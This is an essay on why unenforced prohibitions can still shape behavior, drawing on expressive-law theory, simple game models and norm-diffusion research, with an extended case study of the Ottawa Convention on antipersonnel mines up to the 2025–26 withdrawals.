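# When Unenforceable Prohibitions Shape Behavior: Weapons Bans and AI Governance

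## How a rule can change behavior without being enforced

A prohibition is weakly enforceable if violations are hard to detect, go unpunished, or remain open to powerful actors who never accepted the ban. International law contains many such bans because there is no world police force to enforce treaties and nobody can make a state sign one. The treaties against antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions and biological weapons all have at least one of these weaknesses, as do many of the limits that governments and companies have begun to set on artificial intelligence (AI). Research in law, economics and political science, most of it from the 1990s onward, describes how a rule can change behavior without a penalty. This research contradicts the common view that such rules are worthless, or even harmful, because honest parties follow them and dishonest ones do not.

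Each weakness needs a different remedy. Where breaches are hard to see, a treaty needs verification, a way for one party to check that another is complying. A laboratory that grows a pathogen to make a vaccine can look the same from outside as one that grows it to make a weapon. Other breaches are visible but go unpunished because the violator is too strong to punish or too useful to offend. A treaty also binds only its states parties, the states that have legally accepted it, so a non-party that builds the forbidden weapon does not violate it. Inspectors would help with the laboratory, but not with a great power that stayed out of the treaty.

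Economists usually explain obedience to law by penalties, and sociologists by legitimacy, the belief that whoever made the rule had the right to make it. A weakly enforceable prohibition lacks penalties, and it has little legitimacy where the strongest actors reject it. So if such a ban works, something else must explain at least part of its effect.

### Focal points, information and esteem

In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, the law professor McAdams (2000) uses focal points to explain law's expressive effects, the changes in behavior that come from a law's message apart from any penalty. A focal point is an outcome people converge on because something has made it stand out and each expects the others to choose it. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked residents of New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City on a given day if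 the two had arranged nothing. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. These answers had no practical advantage over the alternatives, but they stood out, and people guessed that they would stand out to others.

McAdams argued that a law can coordinate people the way the station clock does. If a new country has no custom about which side of the road to use, and the government announces "drive on the right" with no fine for driving on the left, most drivers will obey, because each now expects the others to be on the right and nobody wants a collision. Schelling gives the example of a bystander who steps into a junction where the traffic lights have failed and starts waving cars through. The bystander has no authority and cannot punish anyone, but a driver who sees the bystander wave the crossing traffic forward has good reason to stop.

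This works only for some problems. McAdams separates coordination problems, in which people need the right expectations about one another, from cooperation problems, in which each person does better by cheating whatever the others do. Cooperation problems need a change in the payoffs, which an announcement alone does not provide. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, added that people must know the rule and read it in the same way, and that established custom must not already favor a different outcome. Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2010), in *Inexpressive Law*, warned that a new law can fail to have its expressive effect when it conflicts with stubborn social norms. A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind ought to behave, and a ban on a weapon that armies regard as ordinary has to displace an existing norm.

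A rule can also change behavior by giving people information. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, an account of a lecture by McAdams, a new smoking ban may show that lawmakers now think smoke is more harmful than they used to and that public disapproval of smoking has grown. A smoker may then put the cigarette away out of worry about health or to avoid a quarrel. Similarly, a weapons ban that many military powers support gives a defense ministry information about the weapon's risks and how allies would react to its use. The ministry learns much less from a ban backed only by states that never wanted the weapon.

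People may also follow an unenforced rule because they want to be well thought of. *A Theory of Expressive International Law* (Geisinger and Stein, 2007) extends this idea from people to states. It starts with human rights treaties, under which a government promises to treat its own citizens decently and gets no immediate favor in return. Other states rarely use coercion to enforce such promises. Geisinger and Stein reasoned that if these treaties have any influence, much of it must come from governments' desire to belong to the community of states and be well regarded by it. In their model, a treaty changes a government's estimate of how likely other states are to sanction it. It may also change what the government wants, and it can work indirectly through domestic lawmaking and citizens' market choices.

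Geisinger and Stein also thought that the pull depends on a wider system of cooperation. A state that trades, negotiates and sits on committees with others has more standing to lose than an isolated one. They therefore worried about "rebel States", and noted that making a treaty may itself affect how ready such states are to defy a norm. Their argument treats a state like a person with a reputation to protect. They acknowledge that this is a convention, and that it fits badly when a decision comes out of a struggle between ministries, experts and parties.

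### Two rivals and a choice to build

A small game shows what each mechanism can and cannot do. Two rival states each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build a new weapon. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If both build, each gets 2. If only one builds, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Suppose restraint is worth 4 to a state if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival builds, while building is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if it builds. If *p* is the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 2/3. Economists call this an assurance game. Neither state wants to build if the other will not, but each would rather build than be the only one without the weapon. A state that puts the chance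 of its rival's restraint at 60 percent will build. If a public treaty with no inspectors or penalties raises that estimate to 70 percent, the same state will hold back. Even here, a state's promise of restraint is not fully reliable, because a state that meant to build would still get 3 instead of 2 if its rival held back.

If the lone builder's payoff rises from 3 to 5, the expected payoff from building becomes 2 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival holds back. The expected payoff from holding back is 4*p*, which is larger only if *p* is greater than 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by building and only 4 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and announcing intentions will not lead either state to hold back.

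Stigma, the disapproval attached to a weapon or practice, can change behavior without enforcement because it makes using the weapon or practice less attractive even where it is legal. Suppose stigma lowers the payoff of any state that builds by 1.5. The payoff from building is then 0.5 + 3*p*, and restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/2.

| One state's choice | Rival's choice | Assurance game | Lone builder gets 5 | Lone builder gets 5, stigma costs 1.5 |
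| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrain | Restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Restrain | Build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Restrain | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Build | Build | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Restraint pays if *p* is above | | 2/3 | never | 1/2 |

If stigma lowers the payoff from breaking the rule by *s*, the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma is 2 − *s*. A stigma of less than 1 therefore doesn't change behavior. A stigma between 1 and 2 turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which a state does best to hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Above 2, a state does best to hold back whatever its rival does.

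Secrecy weakens stigma, because others condemn a state only if they catch it. If a state expects to keep its program hidden half the time, a stigma of 1.5 lowers its expected payoff from building by only 0.75, and it always does better to build. A moderate stigma may also restrain neither state if only one of them feels it. If one state feels a stigma of 1.5 and its rival feels none, the rival builds no matter what. The first state, knowing this, gets 0 by holding back and 0.5 by building, so it builds too. It would give up a weapon its rival keeps only if the stigma were above 2.

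### Laboratory evidence

*Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) describes an experiment by Bohnet and Cooter that is the closest laboratory parallel to the assurance game. Groups of players chose between two options, one of which was best for all if everyone picked it, and many groups failed to reach that outcome. In a second version, Bohnet and Cooter added 20 cents to the payoff of the inferior option, along with a 10 percent chance that anyone who chose it would be "punished" by 200 cents. The two changes cancel out on average, yet players chose the better option significantly more often. McAdams and Nadler note a possible flaw in the experiment. People who dislike risk may fear a small chance of a large loss more than the equivalent average loss, so the penalty may have partly worked as an ordinary deterrent.

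Their own experiment removed penalties entirely and used a harder game, Hawk/Dove (also known as Chicken), in which each player either insists or gives way. A player who insisted while the other gave way won $2, and the other got nothing. If both gave way, each got $1, and if both insisted, each lost $1. The players share an interest in avoiding a clash but disagree about who should yield, so any recommendation favors one of them. Before they know whom it will favor, both stand to gain from following it, because players who all obey a coin toss earn $1 a round on average, while players who choose at random in the equilibrium proportions earn 50 cents. Once the recommendation is made, the player told to give way expects to earn nothing.

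McAdams and Nadler recruited 103 undergraduates, who played about nine rounds, never twice against the same person. Some sessions had no recommendation. In others, the experimenter spun a spinner in full view to select one of the two outcomes. In the rest, a fellow student wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. The experimenter chose this "leader" at random in some sessions and by a quiz on a recent election in others. The experimenter told everyone they were free to ignore the message.

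With no message, players made the choice that would have been recommended 51 percent of the time, about what chance would give. They made it 65 percent of the time with the spinner, 74 percent with the randomly chosen leader, and 76 percent with the quiz winner. The difference between the spinner and the quiz winner was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of leader was not. The spinner result is striking because nobody could have thought a spinner legitimate or wise. Players' answers to a questionnaire afterward suggested something closer to stigma. They rated opponents who followed the message as fairer, and they regarded insisting as fair only when the message had called for it.

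The participants in that game were students playing for a few dollars, and the game was designed to include an element of coordination. The 2008 experiments tested whether that element is necessary. In one, 361 people recruited online imagined a dispute with a stranger over a cat that both had innocently acquired. Some read that the law gave the cat to the stranger, others that no court had ever settled the question, and all read that neither police nor courts would get involved. For half the participants, the worst outcome was for both sides to insist on having the cat, because it would then go to a distant shelter that might destroy it. The rest faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which insisting was the better choice whatever the stranger did. The legal rule influenced choices only in the first version, which had an element of coordination. The theory predicts this result, which suggests that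 unenforced bans are less likely to work on weapons that every state would want even if all its rivals gave them up. However, the choices were hypothetical, and McAdams and Nadler dropped 129 of 490 respondents for failing questions about the scenario.

How a rule is made also seems to matter. In an experiment by Tyran and Feld, which McAdams and Nadler also describe, members of groups of three could contribute to a common pot, but each always earned more by withholding. A deduction too small to change that incentive tripled contributions when the group had voted for it, but not when the experimenters imposed it. In *The Democracy Premium in Expressive Law*, Hermstrüwer and Khesali (2025) let participants vote on a rule in a game about stealing, and found significantly less stealing when participants learned the result of the vote. Both findings fit the information mechanism, since players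 can learn from a vote what the others intend or approve. They also suggest that a ban will constrain those who helped make it more than those who stayed away.

### Swiss voting fines

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to separate the effect of a law's message from the effect of its penalties. In *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, the economist Funk (2004) studied a case where the penalty was nearly zero. In 1951, five Swiss cantons (federal states) required citizens to vote and fined those who did not, usually one franc, or less than a dollar. Four of them later abolished the duty at different times, while Schaffhausen kept it. Funk compared turnout in national parliamentary elections in all cantons from 1951 to 1999, controlling for lasting differences between cantons, nationwide trends, and changes in age, education, population and unemployment.

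Abolishing the duty to vote cut average turnout by between six and ten percentage points, depending on how Funk weighted the cantons. To check whether the loss of the one-franc fine could explain the drop, she looked at postal voting, which cantons had also introduced. Postal voting saves people a trip to the polls, which is worth far more than a franc, but it had no significant effect on turnout. She concluded that people had been responding to the duty and not to the fine.

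The effect varied widely by canton. Turnout fell by 16 to 18 points in Aargau, where about 80 percent of citizens had been voting, and by about 5 to 11 points in St. Gallen and Thurgau. In Zurich there was no significant effect. Zurich was the last of the four to abolish the duty to vote and had the lowest turnout by then. Its citizens had largely stopped obeying the rule already, so repeal changed little. Zurich had also raised its fine from one franc to ten, and Funk suspects that people began to see a fine of that size as a price they could pay with a clear conscience.

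Funk is cautious about drawing conclusions from four repeals. A canton may have dropped the duty because turnout was already collapsing, and St. Gallen shows signs of that. When she allowed each canton its own trend over time, only Aargau still showed a large, clear effect, though that method leaves little variation to measure. The duty was also partly enforced. The yearly one-franc bill reminded people of it, and the local officials who collected the money knew who had stayed at home. The study supports the modest claim that a rule with a trivial penalty can sustain a habit most people already share. It offers little evidence on whether announcing such a rule could create the habit, which is what most new prohibitions have to do.

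### Schauer's objection

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer doubts that law changes behavior much without coercion. His book *The Force of Law* (2015) opens with the sentence "Law makes us do things we do not want to do," as Rasmusen (2015) reports in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*. Schauer argues that people often act as the law requires, but mostly because they wanted to anyway or thought it right. He therefore judges law's influence by whether it moves people who want to do something else, and in those cases he finds coercion nearly everywhere. He accepts that there may be people like the "puzzled man" of the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who simply wants to know what the law requires and then does it, but he thinks they are too rare to matter much. He also counts social pressure as coercion. If a law works by stirring up the disapproval of neighbors, he writes, it is "simply outsourcing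 its coercive power to private actors."

Nadler (2017), in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, answers that Schauer defines coercion so broadly that it covers all of social life. People take their beliefs and aims largely from the groups they belong to, and if every such influence is coercive, the word no longer distinguishes anything. She also thinks focal points can guide behavior without coercion. A driver who stops because the crossing traffic is about to move is responding to the other driver, not to a threat from the state. But she grants Schauer that there is probably no evidence that people willingly set aside their own firm moral or policy judgments because the law differs. In her examples, a doctor who believes in assisted dying and a parent who thinks vaccines are dangerous comply, if they do, because of a threat.

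Schauer's disagreement with Geisinger and Stein is partly about what counts as coercion. If a government gives up a weapon for fear of disgrace, Schauer considers it coerced, while Geisinger and Stein consider it moved by esteem, and the weapon is gone either way. They also disagree about facts, and there Schauer has the stronger position in the hardest cases. A general staff convinced that a weapon is vital, in a state that cares little for outside opinion, is like Nadler's doctor with the threat removed. Schauer's skepticism is useful in easier cases too, because what looks like obedience to an unenforced ban may have an ordinary cause, such as fear of retaliation or a weapon that never worked well.

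### How a norm spreads among states

The accounts so far assume that the disapproval already exists. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), probably the most influential account of how states come to share a standard of conduct, examines where the disapproval comes from and why it sometimes spreads quickly. It divides the life of a norm into three stages.

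In the emergence stage, people whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that a familiar practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker shaken by the sight of the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross and pressed for the first Geneva Convention. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs usually need an organization to work from, and they cannot coerce powerful states. Most emerging norms also need a written rule before they spread, because the rule settles what counts as a violation and lets states coordinate their disapproval, though Finnemore and Sikkink note that women's suffrage spread without one.

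The cascade is the phase in which a norm spreads quickly because states copy and press one another. Even governments that face no demand for the norm at home adopt it. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute this to their wanting to belong, to be esteemed, and to look legitimate abroad, which also makes them look legitimate to their own citizens. By this phase, enough states have accepted the norm to change what it means to be a respectable state, or a respectable member of a narrower group such as liberal or European states. The narrower group matters because a government may care a good deal about its allies' opinion and hardly at all about the world's. Nadler makes a similar argument about individuals, that law influences them through the groups they identify with.

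The last stage is internalization, when a norm is so widely accepted that people follow it almost automatically and no longer debate it. Few people now discuss, for example, whether women should vote or whether an army may fire on medics. Professional training does much to internalize norms, as when soldiers learn a rule as part of their trade.

A norm moves from emergence to cascade at a tipping point, when enough states, or important enough ones, have adopted it that it begins to spread quickly. Finnemore and Sikkink propose that this rarely happens before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage is their best-documented example. Twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, had given women the vote by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls Convention. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. They see the same pattern in the campaign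 against antipersonnel mines, where about sixty states supported a ban by May 1997 and many others quickly followed.

They present the one-third figure as tentative, and it should be treated that way because it rests on a few norms that did cascade. A fair test would also count the norms that reached a third of states and went no further. They also admit that scholars had not explained why tipping happens. Timing may be easier to plan than they supposed. In 2019 Margarita Petrova used the treaties on mines and cluster munitions to argue that campaigners and leading states can engineer a cascade, and that a norm can take off because great powers oppose it.

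A norm's spread depends on which states adopt it as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical when the norm cannot achieve its practical aim without that state. In a ban on mines, France and Britain were critical because they produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to join, and the mine treaty's cascade of signatures happened even though the United States refused. But those signatures don't determine what the holdouts do with their weapons, and in a contest between a few powerful rivals, the holdouts may be the only states whose conduct matters.

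### Cover, selection and four questions

A ban can be harmful as well as ineffective. Cover is the benefit a party gets when a ban earns it credit or lowers suspicion of it without improving its conduct. The party that exploits cover is a defector, one that keeps doing the prohibited thing, openly or in secret, while others hold back. In the game above, suppose one state feels a stigma of 1.5 from building, its rival feels none, and a state that builds alone gets 5. If the rival builds openly, both build, and the rival gets 2. If the rival instead signs a treaty, persuades the first state that it will probably comply, and builds in secret, the first state holds back and the rival gets 5. Cover is therefore worth 3 to the rival. Greater trust helped in the assurance game, but here it leads the honest state to hold back while its rival builds.

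A government may also use a human rights treaty as cover, signing it and receiving praise while changing nothing. A much-disputed statistical study by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway suggested that human rights practices may even worsen after ratification.

The opposite mistake is the selection effect, which is crediting a treaty with good behavior when most of the states that joined would have behaved that way anyway. If a hundred countries with no missile programs signed a ban on missiles, their compliance would be excellent, but the ban would not have caused it. Some scholars think much of international law is like this. According to Geisinger and Stein, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner hold that international norms are at best by-products of cooperation among states whose preferences were already fixed. Funk could guard against the selection effect by comparing each canton with its own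 past and with cantons that changed nothing. Researchers who study weapons treaties seldom have twenty-six similar states to compare or a penalty as small as one franc, so they have to use less tidy evidence.

Four questions bring out most of it, and they apply to a company's promise about its AI systems as well as to a treaty.

1. *Did conduct change from what it would otherwise have been?* The comparison is with the likely course of events in the absence of the ban. A weapon that armies were already abandoning is weak evidence for the treaty that forbade it.
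2. *Did actors who never accepted the rule change too?* Non-parties did not select themselves into the treaty, so if they give up the weapon, the selection effect cannot be the reason. Stigma might be, though so might cost or a better substitute.
3. *Did violators deny, justify or formally withdraw, or did they ignore the rule?* Finnemore and Sikkink regard justification as the trace a norm leaves. A government that thought a practice perfectly normal would see no need to explain it.
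4. *Did anyone use the rule to hide or excuse conduct?* A signature can deflect inspection, and a narrow definition can make a neighboring practice look permitted.

A government that denies having a forbidden weapon concedes that having one would be shameful, which suggests that the norm has some force. But if the denial is false and others believe it, the ban has also helped that government hide the weapon.

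## The ban on antipersonnel mines

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive device that goes off when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it. Armies lay these mines to slow infantry and guard positions. But a civilian can set one off as easily as a soldier can, and a mine may stay live for decades after a war ends. The 1997 Ottawa Convention, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, bans all such mines. The treaty has almost no means of enforcement, and the United States, Russia and China never joined, so scholars often use it to test whether a weakly enforceable prohibition can still change what armies do.

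### A treaty made without the great powers

Governments first tried to regulate mines through the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members adopt protocols on particular weapons by consensus. When they revised the mine protocol in 1995 and 1996, any of them could block a change, and several relied on mines. The revised protocol left antipersonnel mines legal but required armies to make them detectable, and either to fence off minefields or to use mines that self-destruct after a set time. Russia, the United States, India and Pakistan accepted those terms.

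Campaigners wanted a complete ban. Six nongovernmental organizations, several of which treated mine victims or cleared minefields, had founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. By 1996 the campaign had the support of mostly small and middle-sized governments. That October Canada hosted 50 states at a strategy conference in Ottawa. At the end, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to come back in fourteen months and sign a finished treaty.

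The negotiations that followed took place outside the CCW, and delegates could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, so no state had a veto. At the final round in Oslo in September 1997, the United States made its signature conditional on an exception for Korea, a delay of up to nine years, a definition that would exclude the antipersonnel mines packaged with its antitank mines, stronger verification, and more freedom to withdraw in wartime. The other delegations refused, President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign, and the conference adopted the treaty on September 18. In Ottawa that December, 122 states signed it, and it entered into force on March 1, 1999.

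### A strict rule with weak enforcement

States parties promise never, under any circumstances, to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. They can't exempt themselves from any clause when they join. The treaty doesn't cover antivehicle mines or mines that a soldier detonates by command. It also lets states parties keep some mines for training, and 62 parties do.

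The exception for command-fired mines is a weakness in the treaty. Soldiers may fire the Soviet-designed MON-50 on command but may not fit it with a tripwire. An army can therefore hold such mines legally and convert them in the field.

Parties to the treaty report on their mines every year. If one party suspects another of a breach, it can request clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and a meeting of the parties can vote to send a fact-finding team. The treaty has no standing inspectorate. Punishment is left to the criminal laws that each party is supposed to pass, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that more than 50 parties have not passed adequate ones. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stocks, and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline. Both still hold mines, and neither has faced a formal penalty.

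A dispute between Thailand and Cambodia, both parties to the treaty, shows how the clarification procedure works in practice. Between July 16 and August 27, 2025, mines injured Thai soldiers at several points along the countries' disputed border, and the two armies fought for four days in late July. Thailand accused Cambodian troops of laying new mines and asked the Secretary-General to obtain an explanation. Cambodia answered that the mines were old and lay on its own side of the border. A British mine expert who had worked in Cambodia judged from photographs that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. By October the procedure had produced an exchange of letters.

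The treaty has no inspectors and relies instead on *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly report by researchers the campaign organizes. They use mainly public information and do not work in war zones, so they probably miss some mine use. The campaign also has an interest in showing that its treaty works. But the report documents in detail the violations by treaty members, including governments the campaign would prefer to praise, and no other source covers the subject as fully.

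### Tipping point or deadline

The treaty is one of the main examples behind Finnemore and Sikkink's estimate that a norm starts to cascade once about a third of states have adopted it. The treaty's timeline fits that estimate. The United Nations had 185 members in 1997, so a third was about 62. Fifty governments took part in the Ottawa conference in October 1996, and about sixty supported a ban by May 1997. In June, 97 signed a declaration in Brussels supporting a ban. By December, 122 had signed the treaty, about two-thirds of the UN's membership.

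Axworthy's deadline explains the same dates. He set it when supporters were still short of a third, and any government that wanted to be a founder had to decide by December 1997. The treaty was signed by 133 states that later ratified it, and 122 states signed at the ceremony. Elections also played a part. Britain elected a Labour government in May 1997 and France a Socialist-led one in June, and both governments soon backed the ban. Britain and France were critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. Because they moved at about the time the total passed a third, we can't tell from the dates whether the number of supporters or the backing of these two states made the difference.

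Ratification is a better test because it had no deadline. All 133 signatories eventually ratified, 44 of them by the day the treaty entered into force and the last, the Marshall Islands, in March 2025. Another 33 states that had not signed also joined. Governments that only wanted a place at a well-publicized ceremony could have signed and never ratified, as often happens with treaties.

The treaty's membership reached 164 states at the end of 2017, and no other state joined for more than seven years. The UN General Assembly votes every year on a resolution supporting the treaty. In 1997, 142 states voted in favor and 18 abstained. In 2024, 173 voted in favor and 14 abstained. Twelve states, including the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas, have consistently abstained. Most of the treaty's political support was thus in place before it bound any state, and the states with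 the greatest use for mines mostly stayed out.

The deadline explains when governments decided, but not why so many decided in favor, since they would have lost little by staying away. Social pressure was probably part of the reason. The evidence doesn't support treating one third as a special number, because nothing in particular happened at 62 that wasn't already under way at 50. Petrova's argument that campaigners can plan a cascade fits these events better than the idea that one starts by itself at a threshold.

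### What the members gave up

According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), 94 states parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines. The Monitor now lists twelve producers, all of them non-parties, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing mines. Clearance has been slower, and of the 32 parties that still have a clearance deadline to meet, 26 have been clearing mines for twenty years or more.

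Some of this would have happened without the treaty. Many of the mines were old, and soldiers had begun to doubt their value. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, in which military officers reviewed 26 conflicts, found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. In January 2024, the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, argued for staying in the treaty, saying that mines add little to other obstacles, do not stop mechanized infantry, and need people to watch the minefields around the clock. In terms of the previous section's game, the gain from building alone was small, so a modest stigma was enough to cancel it.

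The treaty's effect is clearest in states that had a reason to want mines. Finland, which has a land border of about 1,300 kilometers with Russia, joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. Poland signed in 1997 but ratified only in 2012, and it destroyed about as many. A government that expected to drop the ban whenever it became inconvenient would have had little reason to pay for destroying its mines.

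### Pressure on states that stayed out

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price described how campaigners persuaded governments that had shown no interest in a ban. They publicized the numbers of maimed civilians, linked mines to older taboos such as the one against poison gas, and reversed the burden of proof. Governments that wanted to keep mines now had to explain in public why they needed them, whereas previously anyone who wanted to restrict a common weapon had to show that armies could do without it. In 2004 Price argued that the ban was moving toward becoming customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, but had not yet reached that status.

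Adam Bower extended this argument in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), which covers the mine treaty and the International Criminal Court. He argues that a treaty can change the conduct of states that reject it. States parties share a standard but also belong to the wider society of states, so they bring the standard into alliances, joint military operations and UN votes, where non-parties have to respond to it. Non-parties then adjust in part, limiting their use or trade and defending particular exceptions instead of the weapon itself. Bower also sees an advantage in not needing the great powers' consent, because negotiators can then write a clear rule with few exceptions, which is hard to explain away.

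Much evidence fits this account. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped making antipersonnel mines without joining the treaty. After the 2024 vote in the General Assembly, Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea said they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their security needs. None of them defended mines as an ordinary weapon. The Monitor found new use of mines between mid-2024 and October 2025 by the governments of Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia, four of the 31 states then outside the treaty.

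Other evidence is less favorable. Several non-parties, including the United States, Russia and Israel, suspended mine exports between 1992 and the mid-1990s, before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have been the cause, though the campaign that led to it may have been. India and Pakistan laid large minefields along their border during their standoff of 2001 and 2002, when the treaty was already in force and both governments were voicing sympathy for its aims. Singapore votes for the yearly resolution but remains on the Monitor's list of producers, and it has said that it considers a blanket ban counterproductive. Bower's argument holds best for non-parties that were at peace or fighting far from home, and the United States has the longest record of that kind.

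### American policy since 1992

American forces last used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States stopped producing them in 1997. In its long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001, it is known to have used only one such munition, in Afghanistan in 2002. The government changed its declared policy on these mines much more often than it changed its practice.

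| Year | President | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Moratorium on exports |
| 1998 | Clinton | Aim to join the treaty by 2006 if the military found alternatives |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | No plan to join; an end to long-lived mines after 2010, while keeping self-destructing ones |
| 2014 | Obama | No production, and no use outside the Korean Peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Commanders may use self-destructing mines anywhere in exceptional circumstances |
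| 2022 | Biden | Return to limits like those of 2014, and no transfers |
| 2024 | Biden | Two transfers of mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Reported order to drop the 2022 limits |

The United States refused to join the Ottawa Convention but still used it to define its own limits. Its 2022 policy promised not to help anyone, outside the context of Korea, do what the convention prohibits. The treaty also constrained the United States through its allies. Before the recent withdrawals, every NATO member except the United States was a party, and parties may not assist anyone in a forbidden act. British or German troops therefore could not lawfully help an American commander lay mines in a joint operation, which was a practical obstacle even for an officer who felt no stigma about using them.

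American restraint also had military reasons. The General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that some American commanders had been reluctant to use mines in the Gulf War because they feared the mines would hurt their own troops and slow them down. Later the United States fought mostly insurgents, and its forces needed to move freely. Nobody can say how much of its restraint came from the treaty and how much from these military concerns. The policy reversals suggest that American governments never internalized the norm.

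The war in Ukraine directly tested the Biden administration's 2022 promise not to transfer any antipersonnel mines, and the administration broke it. On November 20, 2024, with Russian troops advancing, it announced that it would send the mines to Ukraine, and it announced a second shipment on December 2. Officials pointed out that these mines stop working within two weeks at most, and that Ukraine had agreed not to use them in areas where its own civilians lived. As Bower would expect, they were asking for an exception, but the promise still did not prevent the transfer. In December 2025, according to the Washington Post, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to abandon the 2022 limits and write a new policy.

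### Open use, denial and suspension

Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, some manufactured as recently as 2021. Its soldiers post videos of drones dropping mines, including in residential areas of Kherson. At least 46 countries besides Ukraine have condemned or expressed concern about this, with no visible effect on Russian use. After years of abstaining on the General Assembly's resolution, Russia cast the only vote against it in 2024. Geisinger and Stein worried about states with little standing left to lose, and by 2024 Russia's relations with most of the governments that criticized it were already very poor.

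Myanmar's army has laid mines in every year the Monitor has covered, and it has laid more since the military coup of February 2021. It does not hide its use of mines. In 2019 it told the Monitor that it used them where it was under attack. Its soldiers have forced civilians to walk ahead of them through mined areas. In January 2024, near the town of Buthidaung, soldiers reportedly demanded about $700 from the owner of a cow that had set off a mine, and butchered the cow when the owner couldn't pay. Myanmar has voted for the UN resolution since 2022, but the ambassador who cast those votes had broken with the military after the coup, so the army was not using the votes as cover and earned no credit from them.

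Ukraine, a state party, responded differently. In March 2023 a UN commission of inquiry reported that Ukrainian forces had probably fired rockets carrying antipersonnel mines into the city of Izium while Russia held it in 2022. Field researchers linked such attacks to at least 11 civilian casualties. Ukraine promised to look into the reports, opened a criminal investigation, and told the other parties in June 2024 that it fully complied with the treaty. It has not updated them on the investigation since. Ukrainian soldiers have posted videos of homemade mines dropped by drone and of American shells that scatter mines.

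On July 18, 2025, Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the end of the war. It argued that the law of treaties lets a state suspend its obligations after a fundamental change of circumstances, and that Russia's invasion qualified because Russia had promised in 1994 not to use force against it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replied that the treaty expressly applies in war, and that war is hardly an unforeseen change for a treaty about weapons. The campaign has the stronger legal argument. Still, Ukraine offered a legal justification and criteria for ending the suspension, which suggests that it cared about the rule.

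Between 2022 and 2025, being a party to the treaty gave Ukraine some cover. It remained in good standing and condemned Russia's use of mines while evidence of its own use accumulated. The benefit was limited because mines are hard to hide and leave far more evidence than secretly growing a pathogen does. They carry factory markings, they injure people in places where researchers can later interview witnesses, and the soldiers who lay them post the footage.

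Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024 and the highest number since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by MAG, a mine-clearance charity that helped found the campaign for the ban. The Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 84 percent were civilians, and half of those were children. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the total partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines.

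Most of the latest increase in casualties, however, came from explosives left over from the war in Syria rather than from new use. Casualties worldwide rose by 650 between 2024 and 2025. In Syria they rose by 587, from 1,015 to 1,602, as civilians returned home after the fall of the Assad government and walked into these explosives. Myanmar had the most casualties of any country, 1,891, down from 2,029 the year before. Many of the most harmful weapons are also outside any government's control. Improvised mines, most of them made by armed groups that cannot join the treaty, caused 2,077 casualties in 2024.

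The figure most damaging to the ban is the number of people hurt by factory-made antipersonnel mines, the weapons the treaty was meant to remove. That number tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the highest since 2011. Most of the increase came while Russia was mining Ukraine and Myanmar's army was fighting a civil war.

### The five withdrawals

On March 18, 2025, the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, saying that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland's prime minister said on April 1 that Finland also intended to leave. The three Baltic states gave formal notice in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. These withdrawals, the first from the treaty, each took effect six months after notice, ending with Poland's on February 20, 2026.

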